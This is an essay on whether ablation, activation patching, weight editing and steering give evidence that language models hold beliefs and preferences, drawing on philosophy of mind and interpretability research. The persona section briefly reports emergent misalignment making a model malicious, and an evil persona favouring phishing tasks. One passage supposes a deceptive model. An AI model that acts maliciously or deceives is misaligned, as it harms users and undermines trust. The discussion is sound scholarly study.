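# Ablation and editing of model components as evidence for beliefs and preferences in language models

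## Beliefs, preferences and interventions inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Researchers can remove or replace parts of the network while it runs and see how this affects its output. Some take the results as evidence that the model believes certain things or prefers certain outcomes.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a small change to one weight matrix in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, that makes it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The edited model also treated the tower as being in Rome when given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when given a prompt about nearby sights. Meng and colleagues use two criteria to distinguish knowing a fact from merely repeating a sentence. Knowledge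 carries over to new wordings and contexts (generalisation), and it leaves other facts alone (specificity), so a model that has learned the tower is in Rome should not place every other tourist attraction there too.

Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, tested edits of this kind in other ways and got less favorable results. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gives the new location only when the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". If a prompt mentions Rome but not the tower, the model answers with the Colosseum, and if it asks about Paris, the model still answers with the Eiffel Tower. In another test, an edit to where cheese comes from did not change the model's answers for the French word *fromage*, but it sometimes changed them for cheeses such as cheddar and feta.

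The evidence is mixed on whether the edit changed a belief or only a habit of completing sentences that contain a certain name. A person who came to think that the tower was in Rome would stop placing it in Paris, and the edited model does not. But the edit also carries over to a question about travel from Berlin, and a mere verbal habit would be unlikely to do that.

Many people reserve the word "belief" for conscious minds. The terms "belief-like state" and "preference-like state" don't assume consciousness. A belief-like state is an internal state that carries information about how things are and guides output as a belief would. A preference-like state ranks options and makes the model choose the higher-ranked ones. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) uses a similar category, "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes the states of a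 thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims at 70.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result, so that:

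vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has one, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head compares that token with the tokens up to that point, gives each a weight based on how well it matches, and brings over a weighted mix of information from their positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector at that position by a first matrix, pass each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. On one common interpretation, each neuron detects a pattern and, when the pattern is present, adds a particular vector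 to the residual stream.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give a simplified example of attention heads and MLP layers working together. When a model continues "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head copies information about *Michael* to the position of *Jordan*. MLP layers there combine the two names and retrieve information about the player stored in the weights, including his connection to basketball. A second head copies this information to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

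After the final layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model samples the next token from them. A gap of one between two logits makes the higher-scoring token about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices, which training fixes and which stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input, and they last only for that run. Chalmers connects this difference to an old philosophical distinction between standing and active attitudes. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and may also actively judge that it is at a particular moment. In a network, standing attitudes would be in the weights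 and active ones in the activations. The Eiffel Tower edit targets a standing attitude.

A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a weight matrix, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a line along which some property seems to vary, such as whether a statement is true.

### Four interventions and what they test

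Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter sets the contribution to zero, its average or another uninformative value, or projects out a direction, which removes only the part along that direction. If the model can then no longer answer "Paris", that answer depended in some way on what was removed.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. An experimenter might save an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum, insert it into a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

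Weight editing changes a model's weights to try to alter one fact or behaviour and leave the rest alone. The change holds for every later input until somebody undoes it.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Chalmers describes a case in which researchers amplified a direction connected with the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge.

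A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property from a model's activations without changing them. For example, it can be trained on the activations that true and false statements produce. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Meng and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer causal methods. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount an objection based on the same concern in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. When researchers in early probing studies claimed to have extracted a model's beliefs, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a way that suits its content.

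In a 2023 study that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations, such as whether a black tile lay on square e4. When an experimenter changes the activations to correspond to a white tile on e4, the network makes moves that suit a white tile. This intervention shows that the network uses the board information to choose its moves, which the probes alone could not show.

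An intervention can show that a state matters without showing what kind of state it is. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is quite different from intending to make that happen, though the content is the same. If steering along a direction makes a model talk about a bridge, that is good evidence that the direction has to do with the bridge. It doesn't establish whether the model believes something about the bridge or wants something, a distinction that is especially important to anyone looking for preferences.

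Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while inserting an activation or a vector tests whether it is sufficient. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. If two attention heads do the same job, either one is enough to produce the behaviour, so removing just one does not stop it. A component can also be necessary without being specific to the behaviour. Deleting the matrix that produces the logits stops a model from naming Paris, but it also stops the model from giving any other answer.

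Sufficiency always assumes that the rest of the network is working, and it is often partial. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, which lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave to the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single original activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 of those points, which is a large effect for one vector but less than half of the loss.

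### Three accounts of belief and desire

How much results like these bear on belief depends on what a belief is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) review the main theories of belief in order of how much internal structure each requires.

The representational account has the strictest requirements. To believe that the tower is in Rome is to have an inner state with that content and the right causal role, and to desire something is to have an inner state that represents it and moves one to bring it about. Jerry Fodor's version sets three conditions: the states can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), they have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. The account is about inner states, so internal evidence is central to it. That evidence is easy to get for language agents, the main concern of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.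 These are programs built around a language model that keep their observations and goals as English sentences in a file anyone can read. A bare language model has no such file, so experimenters have to look for these states among its weights and activations.

On the dispositional account, a belief is a pattern in what a system does and would do. According to Robert Stalnaker, a system desires something if it is inclined to act in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it is inclined to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if that belief and all its others were true. The edited GPT-J doesn't fit this definition neatly, because its answers point to Rome or Paris depending on how the prompt begins. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. He treats a being with only part of the usual pattern as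 a borderline believer, and the edited model would be at most that. On the dispositional account, internal evidence can help predict what a model would do in untested situations, but the belief itself consists in the dispositions.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those attitudes explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that this does not require any particular internal correlate, such as a neuron for each belief. On this view, an experiment on a model's internals matters only indirectly, by giving an interpreter more behaviour to explain or a better way to predict it.

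Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test in this spirit. They asked models for 16 judgements and decisions on each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. The predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Inferring a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. An interpretationist can take this as direct support for attributing beliefs to the stronger models, at least on questions of this sort. Someone who sides with Fodor would still ask what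 inside the model corresponds to the number, which Smolin and Wilder did not try to find.

### The model, the character and the persona

Whichever account is right, an experimenter who finds a belief-like state still has to work out whose belief it represents. Suppose a prompt contains a story about a tourist who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of the tourist's mistaken belief, and a probe or patch may pick up that belief even if the model itself takes the tower to be in Paris.

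A persona is the character the model plays in a given context. Its usual persona is a helpful assistant, but a prompt can ask it to play Aristotle instead. A model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun orbits the Earth, but this doesn't show that it has stopped representing the opposite as true.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model believes the claims it makes in character. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five character types from past periods, and used truth probes to score claims that these characters would have accepted but that are now known to be false. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Further training on 300 in-character answers per persona made the model identify as the character 98 per cent of the time, but raised the scores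 by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious across many subjects, had a much larger effect, raising the scores of falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand and grant that the probes may measure something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

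Other findings suggest that a role can change a model's internal representations more than the role-play study found. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a claim represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. These changes mostly affected what the conversation was about and left generic information unchanged, which may be part of why the role-play study, which used short isolated statements, found so little change. Preferences seem to shift as well. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that encodes how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing.

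If that holds widely, there may be no single set of preferences behind the personas. Beckmann and Butlin consider several candidates for what holds such states, including the model as a whole, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the persona. Different interventions bear on different candidates. A weight edit changes the model in every conversation and under every persona, while steering affects only the runs in which someone applies it. To separate the model's preferences from the assistant's, an experimenter has to test an ablation on other personas as well as the default assistant.

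## What an internal state must be like to count as a belief

An experiment that removes or rewrites one belief assumes that a model's beliefs are separate enough for one to change while the rest stay the same. Philosophers were debating this assumption about tiny networks in the early 1990s. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks store information in a way that means nothing in them could be a belief.

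Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Eliminativists hold that beliefs do not exist, and compare them to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning objects gave off. Later chemists rejected the idea.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if networks of a certain kind give the best account of human memory, then people have no beliefs. They thought it was too early to know whether such networks do give the best account. They also expected some readers to reject the networks instead, on the grounds that people obviously have beliefs. Language models are known to be neural networks, but it is an open question whether they store information in the way the argument requires.

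### How common sense treats beliefs

According to Ramsey and colleagues, beliefs as commonly understood are semantically interpretable, functionally discrete and causally active. They call this cluster of claims propositional modularity.

A belief is semantically interpretable because it has a content, such as that there is a dog nearby. Everyday generalisations about beliefs depend on that content. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is one.

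Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could have this belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that learning where the keys are may lead Henry to conclude that they are not in his jacket. But he may not draw that conclusion, and people sometimes search the bedroom for keys they believe are in the kitchen.

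Beliefs cause other beliefs and behaviour, and one belief can have an effect on a given occasion while another has none. In an example from Ramsey, Stich and Garon, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both.

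The same holds for desires. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at the office. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, although her desire to send e-mail would have been enough by itself. Her case shows a weakness of ablation as a test, because she would still go to the office if someone removed the desire that moved her.

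Many older models of memory have propositional modularity built in. In a semantic network, each proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes only that proposition, and a search can finish without activating it. This modularity concerns single beliefs, unlike the larger-scale modularity that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports.

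### Networks A and B

To show what a system without propositional modularity looks like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify sentences about animals as true or false. Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each sentence is a string of 16 ones and zeros, the first eight for the animal and the last eight for what it has. "Dogs" is 11000011, for example, and "have fur" is 00001111. Each hidden unit computes:

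hidden value = f(weight₁ × input₁ + … + weight₁₆ × input₁₆ + bias)

Here f is a simple non-linear function, and the bias is a constant learned during training, along with the weights. The output unit combines the four hidden values in the same way.

The training set had ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training stopped when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences it had not seen, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

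Network A stores what it has learned in 73 numbers, 68 weights and five biases. All four hidden units contribute to every answer, and each weight helps with many sentences. No part of the network represents only "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of that sentence played a role in a particular answer.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this sentence would add one node. Network B differs from Network A in many of its weights, and they argue that no separate part of it corresponds to the new sentence.

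They also conclude from the comparison that connectionist theory would treat people who believe that dogs have fur as an unrelated collection, whereas common sense treats them as a real psychological kind, about which one can make lawlike generalisations. Their reason is that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and these networks would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe in the terms of the theory.

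### Activation patterns and dispositions

One reply is that the beliefs are in the activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21%, 75%, 73% and 12%. Every sentence produces its own set of four values, so perhaps each set is a belief.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that activation patterns don't last long enough to be beliefs. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they hardly ever think about it, but Network A, their example network, produces the pattern for a sentence only while processing that sentence. It can also have only one pattern at a time, while a person has a huge number of beliefs at once.

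Another suggestion is that a belief is the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. A disposition can last without being exercised, as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues agree that such dispositions last but deny that they are separate, because the same weights underlie all of them. We therefore cannot say that the disposition about the train contributed to a conclusion while the one about the hotel did nothing.

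Chalmers in effect combines the two suggestions, placing lasting attitudes in the weights and momentary ones in the activations. This answers the complaint about duration, because nobody expects a momentary judgement to last. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, had already argued that the two kinds of belief do not need the same treatment. Even if some beliefs are stored as sentences in the head, not all of them can be. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Paris is in France, along with endlessly many similar claims, so most lasting beliefs must be dispositions on any theory.

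The complaint about separateness is harder to meet, but it applies less to a transformer's momentary states than to Network A's. A transformer keeps a vector at every token position, so one run can carry many pieces of information side by side. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues in which probes read whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a model's activations. The probes identify names and countries, then detect which name the model has bound to which country.

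An experimenter could ask the Clouseau question of a language model by giving it the butler's story along with the facts about the hotel and the train, then using activation patching to change one fact at a time. If changing the hotel fact altered the model's verdict on the butler and changing the train fact did not, the verdict depended on the hotel. If neither change made a difference, the model might have been using both facts, or using one and keeping the other as a backup, and the experimenter would have to change both together. This test covers only information the model takes from the prompt. The objection still applies to information stored in the model's weights, because the model uses the same weights for many things.

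### The search for a hidden encoding

Critics of Ramsey and colleagues suggested that a trained network might have a discrete encoding that is hard to see, like a word processor's. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by looking through the memory addresses. Someone who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for networks, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to the critics to show that such an encoding is likely.

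Weight editing can be read as a search for an encoding in which each fact can be changed separately. The Eiffel Tower edit aimed to change one fact in GPT-J and leave the rest alone, as one could change a single sentence in a word processor.

An experimenter can make an edit of this sort to Network B. The code for "have eggs" is 11001000, the only one of the eight codes for what an animal has that begins with two ones. The two corresponding input units are therefore on for "Fish have eggs" and off for the other 16 sentences. Eight weights connect these units to the hidden units. Changing these weights cannot affect the other 16 answers, because in those cases the network multiplies each of them by zero. The experimenter can set the weights so that "Fish have eggs" produces the same hidden unit values as "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. The edited network then rejects "Fish have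 eggs" too.

This edit doesn't show that Network B had a separate belief about fish, even though it looks like the erasure that would undermine the argument. The eight weights belong to "have eggs", so changing them would also affect the network's response to "Dogs have eggs". The edit works so neatly only because of how Ramsey and colleagues happened to code the sentence. Even with a different code, an experimenter would have 73 numbers to adjust and only 16 answers to hold fixed, so some combination of small changes would usually shift the seventeenth answer and leave the others almost untouched. GPT-J has vastly more parameters, so an editor has far more ways to do this.

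A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the network stored the item discretely beforehand. Better evidence would be an edit that follows a general recipe and has the right effects on sentences that weren't used to design it. An edit also tests only whether a network can gain or lose one item without gaining or losing others, not whether that item can be active in one inference and idle in another.

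### Distributed and discrete at the same time

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, raised a different objection to the argument. They took it to assume that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

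Ramsey replied that nothing in their model is both really spread across the network and able to act separately. He conceded more on whether those who share a belief form a real kind, and he revised what he and his colleagues had said about it.

A small calculation shows what is at stake in Ramsey's reply. Suppose that two units carry two pieces of information, a and b. The first unit has the value a + b and the second has the value a − b, so that:

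activation = a × (1, 1) + b × (1, −1)

Both pieces of information, a and b, are spread over both units, so setting either unit to zero damages both pieces. But projecting out the direction (1, 1) removes a and leaves b unchanged. The information is therefore distributed across the network's units but discrete when the network is divided into directions.

Ramsey could answer that information on a single direction is not truly distributed. That would save the argument, but "distributed" would then mean that no way of dividing up the network separates one item from another. Nobody could establish this for Network A, or any other network, by glancing at the weights. They would have to search for directions that separate the items and fail to find them.

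Separation along directions has limits too. Two units can hold only two perpendicular directions. If the network also stores a third piece of information, c, along (1, 0), then projecting out (1, 1) turns c × (1, 0) into c × (½, −½). This removes half of c's squared length, and the remainder looks like a small amount of b. This happens in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Features in such a network are discrete only to a degree, because an ablation can remove mostly one feature and a little of several others.

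### Discrete beliefs without discrete parts

Egan accepts that many networks lack separate parts for separate propositions and that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity. The trouble lies in how Ramsey and colleagues get from the one to the other. Egan sets out their argument in four steps:

1. The network has no discrete parts that represent individual propositions.
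2. So the representation of a particular proposition plays no causal role in what the network computes.
3. Common sense says that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
4. So if such networks are the best models of human thought, common sense psychology is false.

The second step follows from the first only if a representation must be a discrete part to cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Researchers who work with distributed representations usually assume that these representations have effects.

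Egan adds that beliefs could be discrete even if the theory of the network never mentioned the structures that make them up. In the same way, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics even though the complicated chemical structure that makes it up probably has no special significance in biochemistry. Nobody concludes from this that the gene does not cause the disease.

Egan holds that people ordinarily think of beliefs as internal states with contents and effects, without assuming anything about how the brain produces them. Children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have views about cognitive architecture. The ordinary concept of belief still rules out some ways of producing behaviour. If Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control, the robot could behave just like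 a person without its behaviour coming from beliefs of its own.

The gene example supports the claim that something can be discrete at one level without being discrete at the level below, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a network's beliefs are discrete. Geneticists can treat the sickle-cell gene as a unit because a difference in the gene makes a difference to the disease. Similarly, for a model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to count as discrete, there would have to be a way to change it that had the effects a change of belief should have, even if this meant altering weights throughout the model. If Egan is right, failing to find a component for a belief is not evidence that the model lacks the belief, and what an intervention changes matters more than where in the network the experimenter makes it.

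Egan also discusses a related argument by the philosopher Martin Davies. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because Oscar is a bachelor, and does the same for Elmer, is using one concept twice. Davies thinks this requires a single internal state that contributes to both inferences. Distributed networks often have no such state. The connectionist Paul Smolensky acknowledged that the pattern for coffee in a cup and the pattern for coffee in a jar may have only a family resemblance. Davies concluded that a creature whose mind was such a network would not have beliefs. Egan thinks common sense requires only that a person has mastered the concept, regardless of how the brain makes this possible.

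The difference matters for the cheese edit that left answers about *fromage* unchanged. Davies would count it as evidence against the model having a single concept of cheese. For Egan, the lack of a shared mechanism would not matter by itself, but the failure to draw the same conclusions under both names would, because on the common-sense view, beliefs combine in inference.

### Four conditions and what they predict

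Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from language models instead of common sense. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way for a model to tag claims as true or false and use the tags to work out what to write. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on models. For example, one can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event would earn them a dollar, but a model cannot collect the dollar and may not want it.

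"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" sets four conditions for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Only the use condition is directly about causes, but each implies something about what an intervention should do.

Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy is not enough, because truth correlates with many other properties on any usable set of examples, such as being easy to verify online. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect a model's beliefs, using sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" to their tests, the probes' accuracy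 on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

If a representation meets this condition, then after an edit meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a probe should classify "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true and still classify unrelated statements correctly. If the model now writes "Rome" but the probe classifies the sentence as false, either the edit changed the answer without changing the belief, or the probe was not measuring belief.

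Coherence requires the representation to be roughly consistent. Rewording a sentence should not change the reading, negating it should reverse the reading, and degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. For example, if an intervention raises the model's probability that the tower is in Rome from 0.02 to 0.9, its probability that the tower is not in Rome should fall from 0.98 to 0.1, and its probability that the tower is in Paris should be at most 0.1.

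Functional discreteness is a more complicated standard than the example of Henry's nap suggests. Egan points out that someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something. An intervention that changed only one sentence would therefore be evidence that the altered state was not a belief. Better evidence for a belief would be that the sentence and its consequences changed while unrelated matters stayed the same.

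Coherence is also too weak to identify beliefs without the other conditions. A model could represent other fairly consistent sets of claims, such as what most Westerners believe or what is true in some other possible world. An intervention that produces coherent changes might therefore have altered how the model represents a story or a character's thoughts, rather than its own beliefs.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. If a direction found using sentences about cities represents truth, then reversing it should also make the model treat true sentences about numbers as false. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against strong uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false differed between positive and negative sentences about cities.

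A model that fails the uniformity requirement may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to the people studying it. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of belief. Ablating its beliefs about cities might leave its beliefs about numbers intact. Better methods could also find a regularity that a search for a single direction misses.

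The use criterion requires that the model's output depend on the representation in the way one would expect of a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing activations that seemed to mark a statement as true into ones that marked it as false, then checking whether the model still classified the statement correctly. A systematic drop in performance is evidence that the model was using the representation.

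Worse performance can also come from general damage, so the kind of mistake matters. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper because it gives at least some protection. That answer is wrong, but it makes sense for someone who has lost that one belief and still wants to stay dry. If the model had recommended the apple or produced nonsense, the intervention might just have damaged it generally.

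The example works because everyone knows what the advice is for. The effect of changing a belief depends on what the system is trying to do, so a test of belief has to assume something about the system's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would be quite different from an honest model's. Grammar is easier to test because if an experimenter changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are", whatever else it is doing.

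Herrmann and Levinstein decline to add a fifth condition about how beliefs change over time. The standard Bayesian rule is that after learning E, an agent's new probability for any claim should equal its old probability for that claim given E. They think it is too early to hold models to this kind of rule, though it may be reasonable to ask for some stability within a conversation.

### Information, use and action

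Accuracy and use match two principles that Chalmers finds in most philosophical theories of mental content. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and probes supply evidence of this kind. On the use principle, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on, which is the kind of evidence interventions supply. According to Chalmers, the method behind the Eiffel Tower edit relies almost entirely on use. It takes an activation to represent that the tower is in Paris because of the activation's effect on the answer, without checking what normally causes it.

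Chalmers also points out that the method currently applies only to beliefs or knowledge. He suggests that researchers might extend it to goals by using sentences such as "My goal is that …". If a model completed that sentence differently, this would show a change in the model's statements about its goals, but an experimenter would still have to test whether its choices had also changed.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representation and action as separate questions. They argue that language models do represent the world, because they meet five conditions drawn from philosophical theories of representation:

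- their internal states carry information about the world;
- these states affect what the models write;
- the models reason with them in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning;
- the relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, such as colours;
- training selected the states for their usefulness, much as evolution selects traits.

The second condition depends most on interventions, and Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello network to explain why. Probes read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful probe might have learned the rules of the game during its own training and computed the board from a record of the moves in the activations. In that case, the network would contain no representation of the board. The editing experiment rules this out, because the network's moves followed the edited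 board.

The evidence on the third condition is more mixed. Later work on the same network suggests that it computes its moves from the board partly through thousands of narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such results may mean a model's representations are present but very complex and sensitive to context. A network could then pass the intervention test for representing the board and still do much less with the information than a human player does.

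Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. Agents that write software are the best evidence that they do. Such an agent divides a task into smaller goals, runs tests and changes its plan when something fails, and it is natural to say that it believes things about the code and wants to achieve something. But the user's prompt sets the goal, and the agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session without memories of earlier ones. A critic may add that no internal evidence can establish a belief unless the model also has these stable dispositions.

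Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a system that pursues one goal by various means. They offer two replies. Each conversation may create a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without changing its mind.

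Interventions could help decide between these replies. The second reply becomes more plausible if a model's representation of a fact stays the same across prompts while its statements about that fact vary, and if changing the representation has similar effects under every prompt. The finding that a model can represent a claim as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end fits the first reply better. Preferences need a further test, because a model can represent an outcome without being inclined to bring it about. An experimenter would have to show that changing the supposed preference changes which options the model chooses, across different tasks and wordings, without changing what the model represents about those options.

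## Removing components

The reasoning behind ablation comes from the study of brain damage. Neuropsychologists infer how the undamaged mind works from what patients can and cannot do after an injury.

A single dissociation occurs when a patient does much better on one task than on another. It is weak evidence that the tasks rely on separate systems, because one task may just be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but has trouble running. Both activities need the knee, but running puts more strain on it.

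A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite patterns. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a well-known pair from research on reading. One patient, KT, could read regular words and invented words perfectly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because one of the patients must have done better on the harder task. Many researchers concluded that reading uses two systems, one for stored words and one for spelling rules, and that each patient had lost one of them.

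Some double dissociations are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they look. Suppose patient A scores 80 on one task and 60 on another, while patient B scores 20 and 40. Each patient does better on a different task, but A beats B on both. Both tasks could therefore draw on a single resource in different ways, with B having lost more of it. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. The evidence is stronger if A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other.

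The same logic applies to language models. If removing one attention head changed only a model's answers about the Eiffel Tower, and removing another changed only its answers about the Colosseum, the result would be a double dissociation between two facts. It would look like good evidence for functional discreteness, the property that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought their networks lacked.

### Objections to the lesion method

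To infer what a missing part did, we have to assume that the remaining parts work as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. It would hold if the mind consisted of modules that had no access to one another's information, but Farah thought that processing in the brain is graded, distributed and interactive. She re-examined impairments in knowledge of living things, shifting visual attention, and face recognition, and argued that in each case dropping the assumption led to a more plausible account of the normal mind.

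Suppose a brain injury leaves a patient able to describe tools but not animals. Under the locality assumption, we would naturally infer that the patient has lost a store of knowledge about animals. If we drop that assumption, the injury might instead have destroyed visual information that descriptions of animals depend on heavily, so that intact parts of the brain no longer get the input they need.

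Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) replied that they did not necessarily disagree, but that Farah had not treated locality rigorously enough for anyone to evaluate her claims. The assumption is easier to state precisely for a transformer. An ablation changes the input to everything after it through the residual stream. The later layers keep the same weights, but their outputs can change a great deal. Locality therefore fails unless the changed input does not affect those outputs.

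In 1995 David Plaut raised a different objection, using a network that produced a double dissociation without a module for either task. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, had trained the network to read 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract words, such as "tact". Signals pass from letter units through a layer of intermediate units to units for features of meaning, and then to sound units. A group of "clean-up" units exchanges signals with the meaning units and pulls a slightly wrong pattern towards the right one. The concrete words have more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

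Plaut and Shallice deleted randomly chosen connections in a network that reads words, repeating each kind of lesion 50 times. After they deleted 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, the network read 52.7 per cent of concrete words and 25.4 per cent of abstract words correctly. When they instead deleted 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read abstract words better than concrete ones, getting 42.7 per cent of abstract words and 28.4 per cent of concrete words correct.

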